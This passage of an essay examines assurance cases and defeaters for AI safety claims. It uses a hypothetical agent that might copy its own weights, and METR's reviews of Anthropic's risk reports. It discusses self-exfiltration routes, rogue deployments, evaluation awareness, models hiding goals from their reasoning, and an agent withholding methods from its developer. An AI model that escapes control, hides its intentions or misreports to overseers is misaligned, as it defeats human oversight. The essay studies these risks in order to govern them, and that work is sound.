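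These figures are limited evidence that looking for defeaters finds real problems. The ten defeaters were missing from public documents, but CERN's engineers may have known about them for years. The study reports no changes to the collider, only to the argument. For the 94% figure, a defeater counted as missed only if the three experts noticed it while reading somebody else's finished argument, so defeaters that both they and the team overlooked would not lower the figure. Viger and colleagues expect lower accuracy for newer systems, which have less documentation, and Agent A would be a newer system.

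A more convincing benefit is that the defeaters exposed connections between parts of the system. Four people each wrote about one subsystem. The part about the graphite block and its surrounding absorbers included a claim that they could safely absorb the beam, which would be false if the beam were unusually dense. Nothing in that subsystem controls the density, so this part had to refer to the one about beam monitoring. The four writers found six such connections, all beneath defeaters. Agent A's developer would probably find this useful if different teams wrote about the agent, its network and its backups.

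Some of the engineers who worked on the CERN case had used the method before. In 2020, Diemert and Joyce described using it on seven industrial systems: four in cars, two in railways and one in industrial control. According to Viger and colleagues, Diemert and Joyce found that the method increased confidence in the cases and helped independent assessors. The cases ranged from 14 to 513 nodes, so the method can handle both small and large systems. But Diemert and Joyce presented their lessons informally and didn't publish the cases in full, so outsiders can't check how many of the defeaters were real problems.

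### Defeaters written by language models

Most numerical studies of defeaters came about because language models can produce long lists of them in minutes. The early studies tested little more than whether a model could describe the method correctly. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions about the notation, such as what types of defeater exist. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40.

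The same group then tried a more realistic task in *Using GPT-4 Turbo To Automatically Identify Defeaters In Assurance Cases*. They gave the model nine fragments of real cases, eight from CERN and one about air traffic control, with the defeaters removed. Two assessors rated its suggestions from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). In some trials, the model also received a description of the system or a worked example about a light with a defective bulb.

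| | Without a description of the system | With a description |
|---|---|---|
| Without an example | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| With one example | 2.94 | 3.89 |

The best result was only "moderately reasonable". When the model had an example, its suggestions were worse if it was also given a description of the system, though with nine fragments this could be chance. Shahandashti and colleagues also compared the wording of the suggestions with the 20 defeaters in the original fragments, but did not report how many of the 20 the model missed.

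In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman criticize this kind of study. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, six of which proposed generating defeaters. In one, a model looked for defeaters of 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it had completely identified more than half of the known ones. Graydon and Lehman object that the published arguments are older than the models' training data, so a model may be repeating what it has read. The arguments were also small academic examples, and the known defeaters weren't necessarily good ones. They conclude that no study had yet shown that the approach works.

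Shahandashti and colleagues recognized that the model may have seen the material in training. They reply that they rewrote the fragments in a new format, so the model had never seen most of them in that form. But a model that had read about a faulty power supply in CERN's case could probably recall it in any format.

In the most informative study, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, CERN's and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. The developers of the cases confirmed 25% of the defeaters, or about 43, as reasonable doubts or errors in the argument. If reading each defeater took ten minutes, reading all 171 would take 28.5 hours, or about 40 minutes per confirmed defeater. That would be worth the time if even a few of the 43 were serious, but the published summary doesn't rate their severity.

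In slides also titled *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) reports that reviewers checked whether each defeater specified what was wrong, where in the argument and why. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model, so neither could replace the other. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after making a first attempt themselves.

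A concrete defeater isn't necessarily justified. One suggested for CERN's case was that the collider relies entirely on its beam-loss monitors to detect dangerous losses. But other systems can also trigger the removal of the beams, often before the monitors would detect a problem, so the doubt may already be answered.

Viger argues that such mistakes are fairly harmless, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt, whereas a false claim in a safety argument creates unjustified confidence. This is true of each suggestion separately, but engineers who have just worked through 171 of them may feel that they have covered everything and stop looking. Graydon and Lehman similarly worry that automation may tempt people to cut short the thinking that matters most. They also point out that nobody knows how well people supervise a model's output, which is a different task from finding problems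 themselves.

### Grading the defeaters automatically

Since people have to read all these suggestions, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner tried to automate the grading (*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, 2025). They used the defeaters from Viger's study and the marks two human reviewers had given them: 0 for a missing or unacceptable component, 1 for a generic one and 2 for a specific and reasonable one.

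Their most useful finding is how little the reviewers agreed. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the cruise control case, the reviewers gave the same mark to the "why" component of 42 of 75 defeaters (56%). Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly below zero. The highest kappa for any component in either case was 0.44. Different reviewers might therefore have reached a very different figure from Viger's 52% for concrete defeaters.

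Rohlinger and colleagues trained small classifiers mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had marked alike, then tested them on ones where the reviewers had disagreed. They report an average score of 0.84 out of 1 for matching the marks of the two reviewers taken together, but the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against one reviewer at a time. For CERN's case, its agreement with each reviewer on what was wrong and why was close to chance.

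The classifier also gave the top mark, a 2, in 169 of its 184 judgements on these two components across both cases, so it would save a safety engineer very little reading. Rohlinger and colleagues present its marks as more objective than the reviewers', but a program can be perfectly consistent and still fail to separate good defeaters from bad ones.

All of these suggestions came from GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger. A current model would probably write more relevant defeaters and could read the whole of Agent A's case instead of a fragment. Testing this would require a case that the model hasn't seen in training and judges who know the system well. Researchers would also have to consider whether the model has a stake in the answer, since Agent A could leave out a method that works if its developer asked it to list the ways it could copy itself.

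### Experiments that nobody has reported

None of these studies gave comparable teams the same case and had only some of them look for defeaters. Viger, Joyce and colleagues left comparisons with other methods out of their study. They also cite Habli and colleagues, who complained in 2021 that nobody had systematically evaluated when, how and why methods for assurance cases help. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case added ten defeaters to the ten that the company had listed, but nobody knows how many an ordinary review would have found in the same time.

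Experiments on assurance cases have tested other things. For instance, Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge how confidence in evidence should affect confidence in a claim, to check a set of rules for combining the two. As Viger and colleagues describe it, the rules matched the students' answers about as well as those answers matched each other. The experiment doesn't show whether any method helps people notice that a case is wrong.

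The software inspection studies at NASA offer a model for a suitable experiment. In them, professionals looked for defects in documents whose defects the researchers already knew. An equivalent test for safety cases would use a case with, say, 20 known flaws and give every reviewer the same number of hours. One group would review the case in the usual way, a second would also ask QNX's question about exceptions, and a third would build a full eliminative argument. If the second and third groups did equally well, developers could ask the question without diagramming the full argument. The researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a group could find all 20 flaws by objecting to everything.

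Graydon and Lehman would want a further comparison with the safety analysis that engineers already do. Many published defeaters are ordinary failures that a hazard analysis should find anyway, such as the loss of power to a magnet system in CERN's case. If the engineers had already done a good hazard analysis, the defeaters that matter are the ones it missed, and no study has counted these separately. Graydon and Lehman also suggest that a checklist of common defeaters might help people as much as a language model does.

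It is even less clear whether the defeaters people find are the ones that later cause failures. When engineers find a problem and fix it, as QNX did, they lose the chance to learn what it would have caused. Researchers could instead keep a dated copy of each list of defeaters and compare it with later incidents. Suppose ten agents similar to Agent A leave their bounds over the next few years. If the developers had listed the causes of eight of these failures, they were good at finding defeaters but poor at dealing with them, whereas if they had listed the causes of only two, the lists gave little protection.

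Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 list of assumptions already allows one informal comparison of this kind. The list omits the type of faulty test set-up that later contributed to Anthropic's four incidents. One list is weak evidence, but AI developers now have both safety cases and incidents, so they could start keeping the records needed for more such comparisons.

### Defeaters chosen because they are easy

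These studies also show how a long list of eliminated defeaters can mislead. The CERN team worked from documents that describe the collider's safeguards, so it thought of many doubts that those safeguards address. The documents or CERN's experts could already address about 90% of its defeaters. The team was open about this, and its aim was to record why the engineers trusted an existing system. A developer could deliberately do the same thing to make a weak case look strong, by starting with its evidence and writing down the doubts that the evidence removes.

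Language models make this much easier. A developer with 171 generated defeaters could leave out the 43 that its engineers take seriously, answer the other 128 and report a perfect score of 128|128. Defeater Cards warns about this kind of selection. The studies so far offer no way to detect it, because their judges looked at each defeater separately, not at how the list was chosen.

A reviewer can get some idea of whether the defeaters found real problems by asking what each one changed. At QNX, the doubts led to new procedures, better tests and 13 admissions to the certifier, so they were probably not padding. In Agent A's case, the developer could eliminate the doubt that the tests never took place by pointing to logs it already has, but the doubt about the ten-minute limit would require new tests or a narrower claim. If every defeater on a list can be answered with existing evidence, the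 reviewer has reason to be suspicious, although an honest list for a mature, well-tested system might look the same.

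## What should be done about defeaters that stay open?

Some doubts about Agent A will probably still be open when its developer wants to release it. The developer can withhold the agent, narrow the claim, change the agent, add safeguards, gather more evidence, or accept the doubt as a stated risk. The table applies these choices to the doubt about ten-minute runs. With that doubt open, the estimated chance of a successful copy in six months was about 2.1%, and the developer wants it below 0.1%.

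| Choice | What the developer does | What it can then claim | When this is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the agent | Releases nothing to customers | Nothing about customers' use | A copy could do severe, lasting harm, and no other choice reduces the risk enough |
| Narrow the claim | Adds a timer that stops every run after ten minutes | Agent A cannot copy itself in a run of up to ten minutes | The developer can enforce the limit, and short runs are still useful |
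| Change the agent | Removes every tool that reaches a network | Agent A has no way to send its weights to another computer | The agent is still useful without those tools |
| Add safeguards | Blocks large uploads and watches for copies | If Agent A tries to copy itself, the safeguards will stop it | The safeguards work even if the doubt is right |
| Gather evidence | Repeats the attempts with two-day runs | The original claim, with more confidence | The new tests can settle the doubt in a reasonable time |
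| Accept the doubt | Records the doubt, the estimated risk and who accepted it | The chance of a copy in six months is about 2% | The possible harm is small or reversible, and somebody entitled to accept it does so |

Narrowing the claim is often the easiest choice, but it can leave some risks uncovered. If Agent A keeps notes, it could continue an attempt from one ten-minute run to the next, so the developer would also have to clear its memory or test a series of runs. Developers sometimes narrow a claim only after publishing it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, and three days later the company clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system.

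Gathering more evidence can take too long. The 2.1% estimate assumed that, if the doubt is right, Agent A succeeds about once in 4,500 attempts. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence would take about 13,500 attempts with no successes. With two-day runs on 100 machines, those attempts would take 270 days, longer than the six months the claim covers. The developer could learn more in ten days by recording how many of the four stages of copying the agent completes.

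A safeguard that stops 95% of copies would reduce the risk from 2.1% to about 0.105% (0.0209 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00105), just above the developer's limit. The developer would then be making a control argument instead of an inability argument, and would need tests in which a capable agent tries to get past the safeguard.

Withholding Agent A from customers wouldn't protect the developer's own network if staff kept using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, concluded that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission. They lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust.

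### Who has to prove what?

On a strict view, the developer must show that the bound holds before releasing the system, because the developer knows the most about the system and profits from its release, while other people may suffer the harm. It may also be impossible to recall a copy of Agent A that has reached the open internet. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* states that nobody can accept the remaining risks while a safety case has unmitigated defeaters.

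The main objection to demanding zero residual doubt is that somebody can always raise another doubt. Diemert and colleagues think this demand is impractical because real systems almost always have some doubts that nobody can resolve. Applied literally, it would prevent the release of any system.

Splitting the burden between reviewer and developer would answer much of this objection. A reviewer would have to describe a possible failure specifically enough for somebody to investigate it. The developer would then have to eliminate the defeater, reduce the harm the failure could cause, or justify accepting it. For example, "The nightly backup copies the weights" is specific enough, whereas "The agent may have unknown abilities" is too vague to investigate but still a good reason to keep a safety margin.

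But reviewers can only be specific about what they can see. If the developer refuses to show them the network diagram, it shouldn't be able to dismiss their doubts about the network as vague, and it should have to provide the missing detail.

The amount of proof required should also depend on what could go wrong. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case judged this by how severe the harm could be, how often people would be exposed to it, and whether anyone could control the situation.

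Google DeepMind leaves it to society to decide which harms count as severe, but the reviewers reply that until society agrees, the company has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers. The same division makes sense for accepting risk. A customer can accept a risk to its own computers, but not on behalf of everyone else on the internet. A regulator should set the limit for risks to the public, and the developer should have to show that it meets that limit. Without such a regulator, the developer ends up accepting the risk for other people. It should then at least give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the release date, and publish the reasons for the decision.

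Accepting a doubt properly includes stating it openly. The limitations section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes the possibilities that its models' covert abilities are stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than the company believes. An outsider can then ask whether the report's conclusion would still hold if either were true.

### Safeguards as a precaution

Developers have sometimes added safeguards because they couldn't eliminate a doubt. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than its earlier models had. The company hadn't established that the model could significantly help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule it out. The protections included filters for dangerous requests and limits on how much data could leave the computers that held the model's weights. Anthropic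 introduced the data limits to prevent theft of the weights, but similar limits would also make it harder for Agent A to copy itself.

OpenAI made a comparable decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having that ability and turned on the corresponding safeguards.

In both decisions, an open defeater against a claim of inability was enough to trigger protection, without proof that the model was dangerous. This works well when the safeguard is effective whether or not the doubt is right. A filter for questions about weapons can block them even if the model couldn't have answered them. Such a safeguard is harder to find for evaluation awareness, because the developer doesn't know what the model would do differently outside a test.

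Precaution also has a downside for users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity, so Fable's filters still block some harmless requests. Anthropic also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not reach its next threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and kept the biological safeguards from the previous Fable model.

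In the same document, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic said its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but it chose the more conservative rating. Changing a rating is honest, but it doesn't make the system safer unless somebody acts on it.

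A developer can also act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 probably hadn't met this threshold. The next day, it said in a filing that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Similarly, Agent A's developer could install a firewall as soon as the agent reached the third stage of copying, without waiting for a complete copy.

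### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk while leaving serious doubts open. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They considered nine routes to catastrophe, including Agent A's, in which a model copies itself out of the company and then operates independently.

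METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low and found no significant problem with the argument about the models copying themselves. But Anthropic claimed only that self-copying added little risk of catastrophe, which is easier to support than a claim that the models cannot copy themselves.

Three significant issues stayed open:

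- The model might pursue harmful goals without mentioning them in its written reasoning.
- Evaluation awareness might have affected Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour more than the company claimed.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the training data of later models.

METR accepted the conclusion anyway, largely because the models had limited abilities and because of experience with earlier models. Its scale allows this because a "significant" issue casts meaningful doubt on a claim without changing the report's main conclusion, whereas a "critical" issue would probably change it. Under Assurance 2.0, by contrast, any one of the three would leave the conclusion unsupported.

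METR's approach is more practical for someone who has to decide, but it is only as strong as the remaining reasons. Those reasons were weaker by March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, METR again objected that evaluation awareness weakened the evidence about the model's behaviour. It also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees, which METR didn't expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR recorded its view as "uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals.

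METR still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is relevant evidence, but the Nimrod's engineers also relied on a record without disasters, and such a record depends on people noticing incidents. One of the four incidents that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, and nobody noticed it until August, five months after METR's review. It didn't happen in public use, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it is a reason to give less weight to a lack of known incidents.

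In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied on another employee survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. A reviewer can therefore accept a bound while rejecting the developer's argument for it. Regulators should care about this difference because a poor argument that happens to reach the right answer gives them no reason to trust the developer's next argument.

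The most recent reviews give less reason for confidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The doubt about evaluation awareness is also still open. In November 2026, more than a year after METR's first review, cheema was still asking Anthropic to measure how evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour.

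### What outside reviewers get to see

METR's first review shows why access matters. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training hadn't taught the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

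Reviewers' access has varied since then. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review, but removed nothing from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative to avoid helping other developers speed up their work.

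The redactions may well be reasonable, but they mean the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking the evidence. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case suggest that developers who withhold evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. They also advise reviewers to estimate the remaining risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate, so that it doesn't influence them.

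### What the rules require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

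The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that announced "our model cannot copy itself" while hiding a serious open defeater might therefore break the law, whereas one that disclosed the defeater probably wouldn't. The law doesn't require developers to prove a bound or hire an outside evaluator.

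The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to asking for an assurance case. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models, explaining in detail why they consider the risks acceptable. This justification must include a safety margin and describe foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The companies also agree to use independent outside evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when they can't find a qualified evaluator.

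The conditions that would invalidate the justification are the most useful part for a bound claim, because they turn open defeaters into things somebody can watch for. But the companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so Agent A's developer could follow the code and still decide that a 2% chance of a copy was acceptable, unless the AI Office objected.

### When a decision should expire

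Any decision to accept a doubt should have an end date, because the system and its surroundings change. METR expected its finding about rogue deployments to go out of date quickly, because it thought that within months agents would be able to make such deployments much more robust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that its conclusion about Opus 4.6 doesn't apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed separately in April.

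For Agent A, the natural end date is the end of the six-month window in its claim. Some events should reopen a defeater sooner.

| Event | Doubt it reopens | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A customer gives the agent a new tool | The tests covered a different system | Disable the tool until testers have repeated the attempts |
| The agent completes a stage of copying for the first time | The agent may soon be able to copy itself | Remove its network access and investigate |
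| Somebody releases a free program that installs AI models on rented computers | The hardest stage may have become easy | Repeat the attempts with that program |
| The monitoring fails for a weekend | The agent may have copied itself unnoticed | Search the logs and the network before restarting it |
| Another company's agent escapes by an unfamiliar route | The list of routes may be incomplete | Check whether Agent A could use the same route |

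The developer has to choose these events in advance, or it will be tempted to explain each one away when it happens. METR made a similar point about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had listed the claims that must stay true for its assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because another developer's safeguards might be weaker than Anthropic's.

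Monitoring also has defeaters. If nobody has checked that the monitor can detect a copy, months without an alarm are weak evidence. METR recommended testing Anthropic's monitors on known incidents and on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Diemert and colleagues provide a way to revise confidence as evidence arrives, which they call incremental assurance. The team building an assurance case includes evidence it doesn't have yet, marks it as unavailable, and writes down in advance how much confidence each combination of evidence would justify. One of their examples is an air traffic control system that must detect when two aircraft use the same identifying code. Engineers test it in simulations, which may not cover enough situations. The simulations are based on real operations, but that alone justifies only low confidence that they cover enough. If an analysis also showed that they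 include the known hazardous situations, confidence would be high. That analysis isn't available yet, so the team can't have high confidence that the system detects duplicate codes in time.

New evidence can also lower confidence. For Agent A, the rules might look like this:

- The 60 ten-minute attempts alone justify low confidence.
- Two-day runs in which the agent never gets past the first stage raise it to moderate.
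- A proof that the machine's only network connection blocks the weights, together with an inspection of the machine, raises it to high.
- A run in which the agent reaches the third stage lowers it to low again, unless the proof and the inspection are already in place.

*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) extends this idea to systems already in use. Its method, Certus, describes confidence in phrases such as "very high belief" and can update it from live measurements. Users set criteria for deployment before they assess the evidence. Once the system is running, they set further criteria, monitor their belief in the claims and decide how to respond if it changes.

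A developer that writes down what evidence is missing may keep promising it and never produce it. Agent A's developer could prevent this by setting a deadline for each missing item and limiting the agent's permissions until the item arrives. For instance, it could allow ten-minute runs now and two-day runs only after the longer tests. If it hadn't finished those tests by the end of the six months, permission for the ten-minute runs would lapse too.
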